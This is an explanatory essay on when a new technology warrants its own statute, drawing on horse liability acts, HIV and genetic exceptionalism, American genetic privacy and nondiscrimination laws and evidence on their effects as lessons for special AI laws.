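# Lessons of internet exceptionalism and genetic exceptionalism for special AI laws

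## Special laws, general laws and the idea of exceptionalism

When a new technology comes into use, a legislature can, broadly, leave it to existing law, amend that law, or write a new statute for the technology alone. Lawyers and bioethicists have argued since the early 1990s about when a separate statute makes sense. Their two best-documented cases are the internet and genetic information, which mostly means what a DNA test reveals about a person's health. Exceptionalism is the view that a subject differs enough from others to need its own legal or ethical rules. Critics of the view use the word more often than its defenders do.

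Artificial intelligence has reopened the argument over whether a new technology needs its own laws. Some legislatures have passed statutes that apply only to AI, and a few of these cover only frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Courts and regulators handle many other AI disputes under older law. The debate's terms come largely from ordinary legal practice, and a horse can serve as an example to explain most of them.

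### A horse sale and a horse kick

General law is the set of rules that apply whatever the technology or trade, including contract, tort, property, consumer protection and anti-discrimination law. It covers disputes about horses even in a state with no horse statute. Someone who buys a lame horse can sue the seller under contract law if the horse is not what he promised. Someone kicked by a horse at a riding stable can sue the stable under tort law, which determines when one person must compensate another for an injury, if the stable's carelessness led to the kick. The American judge Frank Easterbrook (1996) used horses to make this point to a conference of internet lawyers in *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse*. Courts have decided many cases on horse sales, kicks, racing licences and veterinary care, but Easterbrook argued that a student learns more about them from a course on torts or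 commercial transactions than from a course on horses, and he thought the same was true of the internet.

Under general law, a judge usually decides disputes after the event. Much of this law is common law, which judges build case by case by following and adjusting earlier decisions. The rest is statute, which a legislature enacts. For example, the Uniform Commercial Code, the American statute on sales, covers both horses and computers. Common law adapts well to new circumstances. *Structuring Techlaw* (Crootof and Ard, 2021) cites an 1854 Massachusetts railway case in which the court reasoned that a new line of business does not leave people without law, because judges adapt the existing rules to it. The drawback is delay, since somebody has to suffer a loss and sue before anyone learns what the rule is.

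A legislature that dislikes the results of a general law can amend it. *Did Equine Liability Acts Save the Horse Industry?* (Sweet, 2011) describes how most American states traditionally handled horse injuries through one of two doctrines. Contributory negligence barred an injured rider from recovering anything if her own carelessness contributed to the injury. Comparative negligence lets a court weigh her fault against the stable's and award her part of her loss. A state that replaces one doctrine with the other changes the rule for negligence claims generally, including those of riders and drivers. Sales law was reformed in a similar way. Karl Llewellyn, the law professor behind the Uniform Commercial Code, thought that rules suited to one-off deals between amateurs, which he called the law of the horse, served merchants badly. According to Easterbrook, his solution was a menu of standard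 terms that merchants in any trade could accept or cheaply replace.

The remaining option is a special law, a statute for one technology or one kind of information. Lawyers also call such a statute bespoke or technology-specific. Nearly every American state has one that covers injuries such as horse kicks. According to the Animal Legal & Historical Center's *Map of Equine Activity Liability Statutes* (2024), 48 states, all but California and Maryland, limit the liability of stables, instructors and event organisers for injuries that arise from the inherent risks of being around horses. Most states therefore have a special law for horses, even though lawyers use "the law of the horse" as a byword for a subject that needs no law of its own.

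Under Florida's version of these acts, for example, a stable is not liable for the inherent risks of riding if it posts a warning sign or has the rider sign a document with the same warning. A rule like this, which protects a business from liability if it meets a condition, is called a safe harbour. A stable loses this protection if it provides a saddle it knows to be faulty.

In this case, the special law reduces the industry's liability, which shows that special laws are not always stricter. Crootof and Ard give a similar example from California. In 2013, after intensive lobbying, the state created a separate legal category for ride-hailing companies such as Uber and Lyft, with fewer obligations than the taxi laws imposed.

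With a special law, the legislature settles most of the question before anyone gets hurt. It may also delegate the details to an agency, which can revise them faster than a legislature can revise a statute. Courts still decide some questions, such as whether a particular horse's kick was an inherent risk of riding, but less is left open for them. The timing also affects who has to push for change. *Technology Law* (2025), a coursebook by Crootof and Ard, contrasts a "wait and see" approach with a precautionary one. If lawmakers wait, the people harmed by a technology must organise to get a rule, whereas if lawmakers act early, the people who profit from it must organise to get the rule relaxed. A few companies with money at stake find it much easier to mobilise than thousands of scattered customers.

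### How wording fits a purpose

Lawmakers also choose how narrowly a rule names its target. Crootof and Ard give the example of a city that could ban AK-47s from a park, or guns, or weapons, or any activity that might hurt others. The last rule is technology-neutral because it describes conduct or harm without naming a technology. US copyright law's restriction on copying is also technology-neutral, since it covers any method, including methods invented after Congress passed the statute.

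General law tends to be technology-neutral, but generality and technology neutrality are separate ideas. Even the Copyright Act has a provision just for agricultural fairs, which Easterbrook regarded with some amusement as another law of the horse.

Lawyers call a rule over-inclusive if it covers cases outside its purpose, and under-inclusive if it misses cases within its purpose. If the purpose of the horse acts is to protect farms that let visitors near unpredictable animals, an act limited to "equine" activities is under-inclusive because it leaves out cows. The Animal Legal & Historical Center lists some acts worded for horses and others for livestock in general.

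Technological change makes these mismatches worse. When Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act, it did not anticipate that people would play music from computers, and the Act leaves out recordings on a computer hard drive. It therefore did not cover MP3 players, which copied music from hard drives, and Crootof and Ard write that it became a dead letter less than six years after it passed. Other rules remain in force after the need for them has gone. When Crootof and Ard wrote, some elevator rules still required a seat for the operator, though modern elevators do not need an operator.

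A law that mentions no technology can still depend on assumptions that new technology overturns. Property law once gave landowners the air above their land up to the heavens. The rule mentioned no machines, but it rested on the assumption that nobody could make practical use of the upper air, and American courts dropped it when aeroplanes arrived.

Many lawyers still prefer technology-neutral rules because they date more slowly. Crootof and Ard think this preference is too hasty. Specific rules are clearer, which matters most when breaking them can lead to prison. They also let lawmakers make decisions that neutral rules largely leave to the judges, prosecutors and companies who interpret them. Crootof and Ard also cite the law professor Paul Ohm's argument that a short life is one of the merits of specific rules. A statute about telephones lapses in practice when people move to the internet,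 as if it had an expiry date. When legislators know little about a technology, a rule that lapses with it may do less lasting damage than a broad one that survives it.

### Floors and ceilings

In a federal country, federal and state legislatures can choose differently between special and general laws. In the United States, federal law displaces conflicting state law, which is called pre-emption. States can keep stricter rules if Congress has set only a minimum standard (a "floor"), but not if it has set a maximum (a "ceiling").

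ChangeLab Solutions, an American public-health law organisation, gives the Clean Water Act as an example of a floor. States may allow less pollution than the federal standard but not more. *The Allure and Peril of Genetics Exceptionalism* (Suter, 2001) points out that federal medical privacy rules under HIPAA, the health insurance statute of 1996, work the same way. According to a guide from Duke University (2022), drafters create a floor by combining an express pre-emption clause with a savings clause that preserves stricter state rules. Other savings clauses preserve the right to sue under common law.

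Ceilings can be harder to spot. *Federal Preemption*, a legal primer by Adkins, Pepper and Sykes (2023), explains that the Supreme Court has treated some state laws as obstacles to a regulatory ceiling that Congress meant to establish. A low federal ceiling can leave a technology with less law than before, because it removes stricter state statutes and may also remove state tort claims unless a savings clause protects them.

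Congress is now debating whether to override state AI laws. A bipartisan House draft from June 2026 would pre-empt them for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reported that the privacy group EPIC was still contesting federal moves of this kind at the end of November.

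### Where the word came from

*Exceptionalism in Bioethics Debates* traces the word "exceptionalism" to political philosophy, where the idea of American exceptionalism comes from Alexis de Tocqueville's nineteenth-century writing on the United States. The word entered medicine through AIDS. In the late 1980s, a group of social scientists met in France to compare how democracies in Europe and North America had responded to the epidemic. One of them, Ronald Bayer, noticed that almost every country had treated HIV as an exception. His 1991 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* put the phrase "HIV exceptionalism" into print, and in the title he asked whether it was ending.

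Ross (2001), in *Genetic Exceptionalism vs. Paradigm Shift*, lists the practices Bayer had in mind. Clinics counselled patients before and after an HIV test, used a separate consent form for it and kept the result strictly confidential. Doctors ordered most other blood tests with little explanation. Clinics treated HIV tests differently because prevention depended on testing, and people might stay away if they feared the result would get out. Doctors also had little treatment to offer anyone who tested positive. But some special rules for HIV were harsh. Bayer later noted that 25 American states had revised their health laws to allow coercion against infected people who behaved dangerously, and that 19 had passed criminal laws specific to HIV.

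Much of the reason for special HIV testing rules disappeared as medicine improved, even though HIV remained a distinctive infection. In 1994 a trial found that giving the drug zidovudine to pregnant women and then to their newborns cut transmission from mother to child by two-thirds. Effective combination treatment followed within a few years. Now that people who tested positive could be treated, critics began to describe the counselling and consent requirements as obstacles to care. In 2006 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended routine testing that patients could decline, with no separate written consent.

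Thomas Murray, a bioethicist and former colleague of Bayer's, brought the word "exceptionalism" to genetics. From 1991 he worked on a task force that studied genetic information and insurance for the Human Genome Project. Murray (2019) recalls in *Is Genetic Exceptionalism Past Its Sell-By Date?* that he began to speak of "genetic exceptionalism" some time afterwards, meaning the claim that genetic information deserves separate treatment from other health information. He had come to reject that claim, so he used the word to name an idea he wanted to argue against, whereas Bayer had used it to describe what health authorities were doing.

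Murray's use of "exceptionalism" became the common one. *Exceptionalism in Bioethics Debates* observes that the word usually appears after strict special rules are in place and somebody wants to loosen them. Defenders of the HIV rules mostly avoided it and said they were practising good public health. By 2019 Murray was ready to retire the term because people used it in so many different ways that it was no longer useful.

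Internet lawyers first debated the case for special laws in the 1990s, in the dispute over "the law of the horse". The language of exceptionalism later spread through writing on technology law. Ryan Calo argued in 2015 that robotics was an exceptional technology, and has called for a new federal agency to deal with it. In 2018, Meg Leta Jones criticized this way of thinking as "technological exceptionalism", arguing that it dwells on how a technology is built and neglects how people use it.

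### Three questions that travel together

Debates about exceptionalism often conflate three questions: whether the thing is different, whether the difference matters to law, and whether a special law would do better than the alternatives. Suter asked these questions about genetic information in 2001, including whether there was "really anything new here" and whether the subject needed special legislation.

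Horses show that a subject can differ in a way that matters legally and still be covered by existing law. Unlike a bicycle, a horse can bolt or kick when nobody has been careless. This hardly matters for a contract of sale but does for an injury, and tort law already had a doctrine for it. Under assumption of the risk, a person who knowingly accepts a danger may be unable to recover when it materialises. Courts applied that doctrine to horses long before the special acts, according to the Animal Legal & Historical Center's *Detailed Discussion of the Equine Activity Liability Act*. Whether the acts then improved on the common law, which is the question in the title of Sweet's article, depends on facts about injuries, insurance and the number of stables that stayed open.

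Whether a difference matters also depends on the rule's purpose. Crootof and Ard borrow a classroom example from the law professor Kiel Brennan-Marquez, who asks students to imagine a world with one set of rules for houses and another for boats. Then someone invents the houseboat. People sleep in it, which is a reason to apply the house rules, and it moves on water, which is a reason to apply the boat rules. Fire safety and navigation may well call for different answers about which rules apply. People can also describe the houseboat to suit their aims. Someone who opposes a new statute will say that both sets of rules already cover it, and someone who wants one will say that it falls into a gap in the law.

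Even when a technology is new and differs in ways that matter to law, amending a general law can work better than passing a special one, perhaps because a special statute would quickly become outdated or because the industry would end up writing it. Conversely, a legislature may start with a subject that is much like related ones because the public is worried about it and there aren't enough votes for wider reform. Suter discusses this defence of special laws as incrementalism. She doubts that it would work for genetics, since lawmakers who believe that genes are special have little reason to extend the same protection to other medical information.

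The three questions also need different evidence. Scientists and engineers can best judge whether something is different, and lawyers whether the difference matters to the purpose of a rule. Judging whether a special law does better requires comparing what happened where legislatures passed one with what happened where they did not. The following sections apply all three questions to genetics, the internet and AI.

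## Whether genetic information is different: the debate of 1991 to 2007

The Human Genome Project, the international effort to read all human DNA, began in 1990, and Americans soon worried about how insurers would use the results. People who bought their own health insurance went through underwriting, in which the insurer decided whether to cover them and at what price. Insurers defended this as actuarial fairness, the principle that customers should pay according to the claims they are likely to make, as a shopkeeper with a history of small fires pays more for fire insurance. They argued that a genetic predisposition to disease should count in the same way as an existing illness. Murray accepts this principle for shops but finds it heartless in health care, where the people most likely to need coverage pay the most or get none.

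### The future diary

The fullest case for separate rules came from George Annas, Leonard Glantz and Patricia Roche, three lawyers at Boston University's School of Public Health. The US Department of Energy, which helped to fund the genome project, had asked them for guidelines on DNA databanks. They found it hard to define a databank because the FBI, the army, blood banks and the state facilities that keep blood from screening tests all stored DNA, and a stranger could collect it from hair on a barber's floor. They therefore drafted a federal statute that would protect the DNA sample whoever held it. *The Genetic Privacy Act and Commentary* (Annas, Glantz and Roche, 1995) starts from the premise that genetic information differs from other personal information in ways that require special protection.

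They compared DNA to a "future diary" because it is private and describes, in code and only as probabilities, part of what will happen to a person. Most people have not read their own, so a stranger with a sample could learn about someone's likely illnesses before that person did. DNA also contains information about parents, siblings and children. Because it lasts, a laboratory that keeps a sample can learn more from it as the science improves. Governments had also used ideas about heredity against people they judged unfit. Suter notes that more than thirty American states once had laws supporting eugenics, the attempt to improve a population by controlling who has children.

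The draft Act required written consent to collect or analyse an identifiable sample for genetic analysis, with exceptions such as police identification. The sample remained the property of the person it came from. The laboratory had to destroy it after the analysis, or remove all identifying details, unless that person asked otherwise. A general consent to release medical records did not cover genetic results, and anyone who broke the rules through negligence owed at least $25,000. By the spring of 1995, the bill was before six state legislatures, according to Human Genome News' *Genetic Privacy Act Introduced* (1995).

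The draft protected only information that came from analysing DNA, the person's own or a relative's. It left out family histories, though a doctor who hears that a woman's mother and aunts had breast cancer may infer the same risk that a DNA test would find. Annas and colleagues admitted that this made their definition under-inclusive. They accepted this because doctors routinely ask about family illness, and a wider definition would have brought nearly every medical record under the Act.

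### What the insurance task force recommended

By the time the draft appeared, Murray's task force on genetic information and insurance had already advised against special protection. Murray and the Harvard biologist Jonathan Beckwith chaired the task force, which was part of the genome project's own ethics programme and met until 1993. *Insurance Task Force Makes Recommendations* (Human Genome News, 1993) lists geneticists, lawyers, ethicists, disability groups and the insurance industry among its members. The task force set out to show how genetic information differed from other health information. "We failed," Murray writes, and he reports that they found none of the arguments convincing for health insurance.

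The task force's report, published as the NIH-DOE Working Group's *Genetic Information and Health Insurance* (1993), accepts that genetic privacy deserves vigorous protection but adds that other health information is equally sensitive. It also notes that genetic information is hard to separate in practice, because medical records mix it with other information and an ordinary medical history is full of it.

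The task force therefore recommended a general rule that no information about a person's past, present or future health, genetic or otherwise, should affect whether that person gets health cover or what it costs. It also recommended that everyone belong to a programme of basic health services that did not depend on having a job. The task force limited this advice to health care and warned against applying it uncritically to life or disability insurance. It also suggested that insurers consider a moratorium on using genetic tests in underwriting until cover became universal, so it accepted a special rule for genetic tests as a stopgap.

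The recommendations anticipated a national health reform that the White House was then preparing, but Congress abandoned it in 1994. In July 1995 the same ethics programme held a joint meeting with the National Action Plan on Breast Cancer. The NIH-DOE ELSI Working Group's *Workshop on Genetic Discrimination and Health Insurance* (1995) presents the resulting recommendations, which were aimed at genetic discrimination.

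### The claimed features, one at a time

Murray replied to the "future diary" argument in a 1997 book chapter. In *遺伝子情報異質論の批判的検討*, a Japanese critique of the debate, Setoyama (瀬戸山, 2002) goes through the chapter point by point.

Annas and his co-authors had relied heavily on the claim that genetic information predicts illness. Murray answered that many ordinary medical facts do too. People can carry hepatitis B or HIV for years while feeling well, and high cholesterol is a warning sign of heart disease. Lawrence Gostin and James Hodge, two health lawyers, made the same point in 1999 with the tuberculosis skin test. Street (2005) told an Oregon state committee, in *Report on Genetic Information in the Context of Genetic Exceptionalism*, that Gostin had earlier favoured special treatment for genetic information and changed his mind. The strength of a prediction does not separate genetic from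 other medical information either. The variant for Huntington's disease, a fatal brain disorder, makes the illness almost certain, but most variants only shift the odds. Gostin and Hodge noted that people can often reduce an inherited risk by changing their environment.

Murray's reply on relatives was weaker. He observed that one person's tuberculosis matters to the whole household, a sexually transmitted infection to a spouse, and a breadwinner's heart disease to everyone who lives on the income. Setoyama objects that these examples show how one person's illness can harm a family, whereas the claim about genes is that a test on one person reveals facts about another. For example, if a man whose maternal grandmother had Huntington's disease tests positive, his result reveals that his mother almost certainly carries the variant too, even if she had decided never to find out.

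Green and Botkin (2003), in *"Genetic Exceptionalism" in Medicine*, gave a closer parallel in gonorrhoea, since a positive test in one person suggests that a partner is infected. But that inference depends on contact between the two, while a genetic test can suggest something about relatives who have never met. This difference may matter a great deal to a doctor deciding whether to warn the mother, but it has little bearing on whether an insurer should cover the son. Murray himself later wrote that how much the family link matters depends on the setting.

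On discrimination, Murray pointed out that insurers already sorted customers by every kind of health information, so banning the use of one kind would be unfair to people whose risks showed up in the others. Genes are unchosen, unlike smoking, but so is exposure to polluted air or water. The history of eugenics is a better reason for caution, but it fits the draft Act poorly, because the Act left family pedigrees and medical examinations unprotected. Eugenic laws predated DNA analysis, so officials judged heredity from pedigrees and from how people looked and behaved.

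Murray's counterexamples are weakest against the argument about storage. Laboratories can run tests on a blood sample from 1995 that did not exist when it was taken, but a cholesterol reading from that year will never provide more information than it did then. This difference supports strict rules on keeping and reusing samples, but it does not by itself show that an insurer should ignore a genetic result while using a cholesterol reading.

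Murray also attacked the idea that every disease is either genetic or non-genetic, which he called the "two-bucket theory". Huntington's disease is genetic and being hit by a truck is not, but most conditions fit neither bucket. Some breast cancers arise from an inherited variant and others do not, and some women with the variant never fall ill. Cholesterol levels depend on diet, exercise and genes together.

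A hospital clerk would face the same difficulty if asked to release only the non-genetic part of a file. Gostin and Hodge acknowledged that federal law already gave extra privacy protection to information about HIV status, mental illness and alcoholism, but argued that a clerk can remove those facts from a record more easily than genetic information.

According to Setoyama, Murray rejected the strong claim that genetic information is unique and needs wholly different treatment, but accepted the weaker claim that it is distinctive and sensitive enough to deserve more privacy. He was therefore closer to Annas on privacy than on insurance.

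Defenders of special treatment can also argue from the combination of features. The Congressional Research Service's *Genetic Exceptionalism* (2008), a briefing for Congress by Amanda Sarata, argues that although each feature is found elsewhere, little other information predicts disease, identifies a person, reveals information about relatives and attracts stigma all at once. But Green and Botkin compared tests by their features and found no clear difference that would justify doctors treating genetic tests as a separate class. They wanted particular caution and the highest standards of consent and privacy for any test, genetic or not, that combines the troubling features and that the doctor isn't trained to interpret. That standard would cover an HIV test in the 1980s but not a genetic test for lactose intolerance.

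### Genes as destiny

Critics also thought that special laws could do harm by teaching people that genes are destiny. Murray warned that the diary image encouraged fatalism and stigma, and reduced people to their genes. He instead compared genes to a blank diary that the owner fills in, perhaps with fewer pages or with some that are hard to write on. Suter found the belief in genetic destiny throughout popular culture, in headlines about infidelity genes and in casual talk of a gene for laziness or gardening.

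Annas did not hold this belief. He had called the diary probabilistic and warned that genes do not determine a person's medical future. In *The Limits of State Laws to Protect Genetic Information* (2001), he acknowledged that metaphors "both inform and misinform". Murray noticed a similar hesitation in an article by Annas and his co-authors, who wrote that genetic information merits unique protection "to the extent that we accord special status to our genes". If the special status comes from public opinion, a statute may strengthen the opinion that justified it. This is a plausible guess about how people respond to laws, but the critics support it mostly with examples of how people talk about genes.

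### One risk from two causes

Two hypothetical women, Carol and Denise, illustrate the charge of unfairness. Both are forty and healthy. A DNA test has shown that Carol carries a variant that raises her risk of breast cancer. Denise has no such variant, but as a teenager she had radiation treatment to the chest for another cancer, which also raises the risk. If each has a 10 per cent chance of breast cancer over the next ten years, against 1 per cent for an average woman their age, and treatment costs $100,000, the expected cost is $1,000 a year for each of them and $100 for the average woman. An insurer that prices by risk will charge Carol and Denise each $900 a year more than the standard premium, if it accepts them at all.

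Now suppose their state forbids health insurers to use genetic information. Carol pays the standard premium. Denise still pays $900 more, because a record of radiation treatment is not genetic information under any definition. Through no fault of their own, the two women have the same chance of getting the same disease, and they would need the same care at the same cost to the insurer. If the law's purpose is to stop insurers penalising healthy people for illnesses they may never get, it is under-inclusive, because it does not protect Denise.

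A third woman, Joan, has the same risk because her mother and sister had breast cancer, but she has never taken a test. Whether the law protects her depends on how it defines "genetic". A law limited to DNA results, like the draft Act, does not cover her, and it may not help Carol much either if Carol's family history points to the same risk. A law that includes family history covers Joan but prohibits much of the underwriting that insurers had always done, and Denise pays more under either law.

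Under the task force's rule, all three would pay the standard premium and the other customers would share the cost. In a pool of a thousand people, their extra $2,700 a year comes to $2.70 per person.

The best defence of protecting Carol alone is that it could encourage testing. Carol had to choose to take a test, and people who fear their insurer may refuse one that could help them. Denise's treatment is already on record, so a promise of secrecy would not change what she knows. The early argument for special HIV rules was similar, as they were meant to bring people forward for testing. This defence works only if the law keeps the result from the insurer, and Mark Rothstein, a professor of law and medicine, doubted that it could. His *Genetic Exceptionalism and Legislative Pragmatism* (2005) explains that hospitals that are asked for part of a record often send all of it, because sorting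 it costs too much. Patients who know this still have a reason to avoid the test.

Suter, who describes herself as a "reformed" genetics exceptionalist, thought unfairness between social classes was more serious than unfairness between individuals. Inherited risks occur at every income level, while environmental risks fall more heavily on poor people and minorities, so a law that covers only genes mostly addresses the worries of the middle and upper classes. Denise could be rich, but someone whose risk comes from years of breathing bad air near a factory probably is not. Suter preferred to protect all identifiable medical information, using the federal privacy rules under HIPAA as a model.

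### Half a loaf

Rothstein agreed with nearly all of this but still thought a legislator could sometimes vote for a genetic law. He considered seven reasons for such laws, including prediction, family, stigma and the public's belief that genes are special, and found them unpersuasive as arguments about information. But one reason was political. Genetic bills had sympathetic advocates and few opponents, whereas a general bill reopened arguments over who should get health care and what employers may know about their workers. More than thirty states had passed laws against genetic discrimination at work, while only California and Minnesota limited employers to medical information relevant to the job.

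Rothstein set four conditions for accepting a second-best law. It must meet a demonstrated need and do some good. It must be drafted to avoid side effects, such as obstructing medical research. It must not delay a better law. Legislators and the public must understand that it is only the best available for now. He thought many genetic laws failed at least one of these.

The condition about delay is the hardest to judge. A weak law can be a first step. Rothstein notes that every state that had set up a police DNA database since 1995 later extended it to more kinds of offender. But legislators had made few amendments to the genetic privacy and discrimination laws of the previous decade, which suggests that they considered the matter closed. He thought a law's expansion depended on whether its powerful backers were satisfied with the first version. The police had reason to keep asking for extensions.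 Denise has no comparable lobby, and Carol's supporters may have no reason to continue once Carol is protected.

The condition about candour fared no better. Sponsors rarely mention the gaps when they announce these laws at press conferences, and admitting to them afterwards would look like weakness. Someone who believes the announcement may take a genetic test relying on protection that the law does not give.

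### Drafting for fairness

If singling out genes is arbitrary, the obvious remedy is a general law against unfair discrimination. Ron Zimmern argued at a seminar of Britain's Human Genetics Commission that lawmakers should look at discrimination as a whole. Wilkinson (2010), in *Genetic information*, calls this "legislating for fairness" and thinks it would not work. She does not favor genetic laws either. In her example, two applicants, Anna and Bertha, have the same risk of heart disease, but Bertha gets a lower premium only because her risk was revealed by a genetic test and British insurers had agreed not to ask for most such results. Anna smokes, which gives an insurer some reason to charge her more, so the example is less clear-cut than that of Carol and Denise.

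Wilkinson's objection is about drafting. She borrows three tests from the legal scholar Colin Diver: a rule should use words with settled meanings, apply to real cases without great effort, and produce the behaviour its drafters want. "Fairness" fails the first test because people disagree about what it means. To an insurer it means that everyone pays for their own risk, but to a follower of the philosopher John Rawls, who held that inequality is just only if it improves the position of the worst off, it means nearly the opposite.

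Defining the word in the statute does not solve the problem. Wilkinson imagines Edward, whom an insurer refuses because he is predisposed to a disease of old age. He says the refusal is unfair, the insurer says it would be unfair to make it cover him, and each claims to be worse off than the other. A judge would have to invent the answer, and the next applicant could not predict it. She proposes that the statute list the forbidden reasons for refusing cover, for example genetic predisposition, family history and current illness. A legislature could protect Denise by adding past medical treatment, but it would first have to decide which uses of health information it wants to stop.

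This is a good objection to a vague duty of fairness, but it does not apply to the task force's 1993 rule, which also named what it prohibited, the use of any health information to refuse health cover or set its price. The rule's difficulty was economic. As Setoyama explains, if insurers in a voluntary market cannot take health into account, they know less about the risks than their customers do. Healthy people can then put off buying insurance until they fall ill. Premiums rise, more healthy people leave, and the market may collapse. A general rule therefore needs everyone to be insured, which is why the task force tied its rule to universal cover. A ban limited to genetic tests carried less of this risk while few people had been tested, so a legislature could pass it without rebuilding the insurance system.

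## American genetic laws and their measured effects, 1991 to 2008

While bioethicists argued over whether genetic information was different, state legislatures passed laws on the assumption that it was. Wisconsin began in its 1991 session, before the insurance task force had reported. Its law barred health insurers, but not life insurers, from asking anyone to take a genetic test, asking whether a customer had taken one, or using a result to refuse coverage or set a price. Ohio followed in 1993, and California and Colorado in 1994. By 2001 at least 34 states had laws of this kind, according to Health Progress, the journal of the Catholic Health Association. That year Suter counted 46 states with any genetic statute, including a few narrow statutes from the 1970s.

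In 1996 Congress passed HIPAA, which barred group health plans, the kind most Americans with private coverage get through an employer, from charging one member more than her colleagues because of her health or genes. Rothstein thought this general rule removed the problem of genetic discrimination for the vast majority of privately insured people. But American Medical News (2008) pointed out that an insurer could still raise the whole group's premium because of one member's genetic profile. People who bought their own policies had to rely on state law.

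### Four ways to protect a test result

State laws applied at different stages of obtaining and using genetic information. Carol, whose DNA test revealed a raised risk of breast cancer, would first be protected by a consent rule. In *Privacy Protection, Personalized Medicine and Genetic Testing*, Miller and Tucker (2015) counted 17 states that required her informed consent before anyone else could test her or obtain her genetic information.

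In 27 states, the hospital needed Carol's permission to pass her result on. Alaska, Colorado, Florida, Georgia and Louisiana also made genetic information the individual's personal property, and Alaska did the same for the DNA sample itself, as the Annas draft had proposed.

A ban on use, like Wisconsin's, applies at the last stage, when an insurer or employer makes a decision about Carol. It protects her even if her test result has leaked, but she has to find out that someone used it. Employment laws were especially weak. According to Rothstein, they stopped employers from demanding a genetic test, but almost none stopped an employer from demanding an applicant's complete medical records, including any genetic results, after making a conditional job offer.

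Washington was the only state to protect genetic information through its general medical privacy law. It added genetic information to the law's definition of health care information, so Carol's result got the same protection as the rest of her file.

### What counted as genetic

The definitions in these laws varied widely. Wisconsin's covered only tests on "deoxyribonucleic acid extracted from an individual's cells". Federal regulations under HIPAA covered information about "genes, gene products, and inherited characteristics", including family histories. In 2008 Congress passed the *Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act* (GINA), under which a laboratory analysis counts as a genetic test if it detects a genotype, a mutation or a chromosomal change, whether it examines a person's DNA, RNA, chromosomes, proteins or metabolites (small molecules that the body's chemistry produces). GINA also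 covers the results of relatives' tests and any disease that has appeared in a family member.

| What an insurer finds in the file | Wisconsin, 1991 | HIPAA regulations | GINA, 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA test showing a breast cancer variant | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Blood-protein test showing sickle-cell trait | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Mother with Huntington's disease | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
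| Husband with heart disease | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| High cholesterol reading | Not covered | Arguable | Not covered |
| Radiation treatment in the past | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

Under GINA, a husband's heart attack is "genetic information" about his wife, though it reveals nothing about her genes. The law counts relatives out to the fourth degree, such as a first cousin's child, and also dependants, who include people who join a family by marriage or adoption. It covers their diseases, hereditary or not. This is over-inclusive, but it has a practical advantage because nobody has to sort diseases into genetic and non-genetic ones, which Murray had argued was impossible.

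The last row is Denise, whose cancer risk comes from radiation. All three definitions leave her out.

### Insurers with and without a law

Hall and Rich (2000), in *Laws Restricting Health Insurers' Use of Genetic Information*, examined whether the state laws had changed what insurers did. They interviewed insurers in states with and without such laws and tested the market directly. They found almost no well-documented case of a health insurer asking for or using the genetic test result of a person without symptoms, either before or after the laws passed or in states that had never passed one.

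The market test, as Health Progress described it, presented insurance agents with a hypothetical employer that had one employee with a variant in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, and another with diabetes. About 85 per cent said they would have no problem writing the policy. The other 15 per cent said cover was available but might cost more. Diabetes is an existing illness that insurers routinely factored into their prices, so even the 15 per cent may not have been reacting to the gene.

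Agents' answers about an imaginary company are weaker evidence than real underwriting decisions, and in 2000 few customers had genetic test results for insurers to use. Health insurers also had little reason to seek these results. They could reprice their policies often, and many customers left, so someone else would probably pay for an illness that was twenty years away.

Although insurers and agents knew the laws only vaguely, Hall and Rich thought the laws had shaped the industry's sense of what was legitimate and had made insurers less likely to start using genetic results later. That is a reasonable reading of the interviews, but a comparison that finds no difference between states cannot confirm it.

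### Consent forms and control

To measure how state genetic laws affected testing, the economists Miller and Tucker used a national health survey that asked people in 2000, 2005 and 2010 whether they had taken a genetic test for cancer risk. Of 81,543 respondents, 0.54 per cent had. Because states passed their laws in different years, Miller and Tucker could compare the change in testing in states that passed a law with the change over the same period in states that did not. They adjusted for age, sex, race, insurance and family history of cancer.

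This method fails if states passed laws because testing was already rising or falling there. Sara Katsanis, a genome policy researcher at Duke University, had called the state laws "very sparse and random", which would make this less likely. Miller and Tucker also found that states whose residents later filed more federal complaints of genetic discrimination were no more likely to have passed laws. But with only three surveys, they could not check whether testing was already changing at a different rate in the states that passed laws.

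The table gives their main estimates as tests per 10,000 people. The ranges are 95 per cent intervals worked out from their standard errors.

| Kind of state law | Estimated change | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Consent to genetic testing | 45 fewer | 70 fewer to 20 fewer |
| Limits on redisclosing genetic data | 37 more | 6 more to 68 more |
| Limits on disclosing any health data | 30 more | 14 more to 46 more |
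| Ban on genetic discrimination | 8 more | 19 fewer to 36 more |

The consent laws cut testing by 83 per cent, measured against an average of 54. The final version in *Management Science* (2018), *Privacy Protection, Personalized Medicine, and Genetic Testing*, describes them as rules that notify patients of privacy risks. Part of the fall came from hospitals, as the share of hospital systems offering genetic testing dropped by 1.6 percentage points in states with consent laws, about a tenth of the average. Patients also reacted, and the fall was many times larger among people who had shown in the survey that they guarded their privacy, for example by refusing to say whether they had taken an HIV test. Critics had already called the separate consent forms for HIV tests an obstacle to care.

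The sizes of these effects are less reliable than their directions. Only about 440 people in the sample had taken a genetic test. MIT News' *How privacy policies affect genetic testing*, a report on the journal version, nearly swaps the percentages, reporting an 83 per cent rise where patients controlled their data and a 69 per cent fall under consent rules. The result for redisclosure limits also depends on the method. Miller and Tucker found an effect close to zero when they looked at these laws alone. The increase appeared once they accounted for the consent laws that the same states had often passed, which had the opposite effect.

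The estimated effect of discrimination bans on testing is not statistically distinguishable from zero, and the margin of error runs from a third fewer tests to two thirds more. Nearly nine in ten respondents already lived under such a ban, which left few states for comparison. The bans may also have had offsetting effects, reassuring patients but making insurers less willing to pay for tests whose results they could no longer use.

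Miller and Tucker cautiously favoured special laws. Genetic privacy laws had effects beyond those of general health privacy laws, and no detectable effect on HIV tests or flu jabs. Miller and Tucker (2017), in *Frontiers of Health Policy*, explained that they meant only that patients regard genetic data as different, not that it is medically different. But their figures also support the other side. The general limit on disclosure raised genetic testing by nearly as much as the limit specific to genetic data, and it raised HIV testing as well. Only one kind of special law, the genetic consent rule, clearly changed behaviour for the worse, though its sponsors presumably meant it as a protection.

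### Thirteen years in Congress

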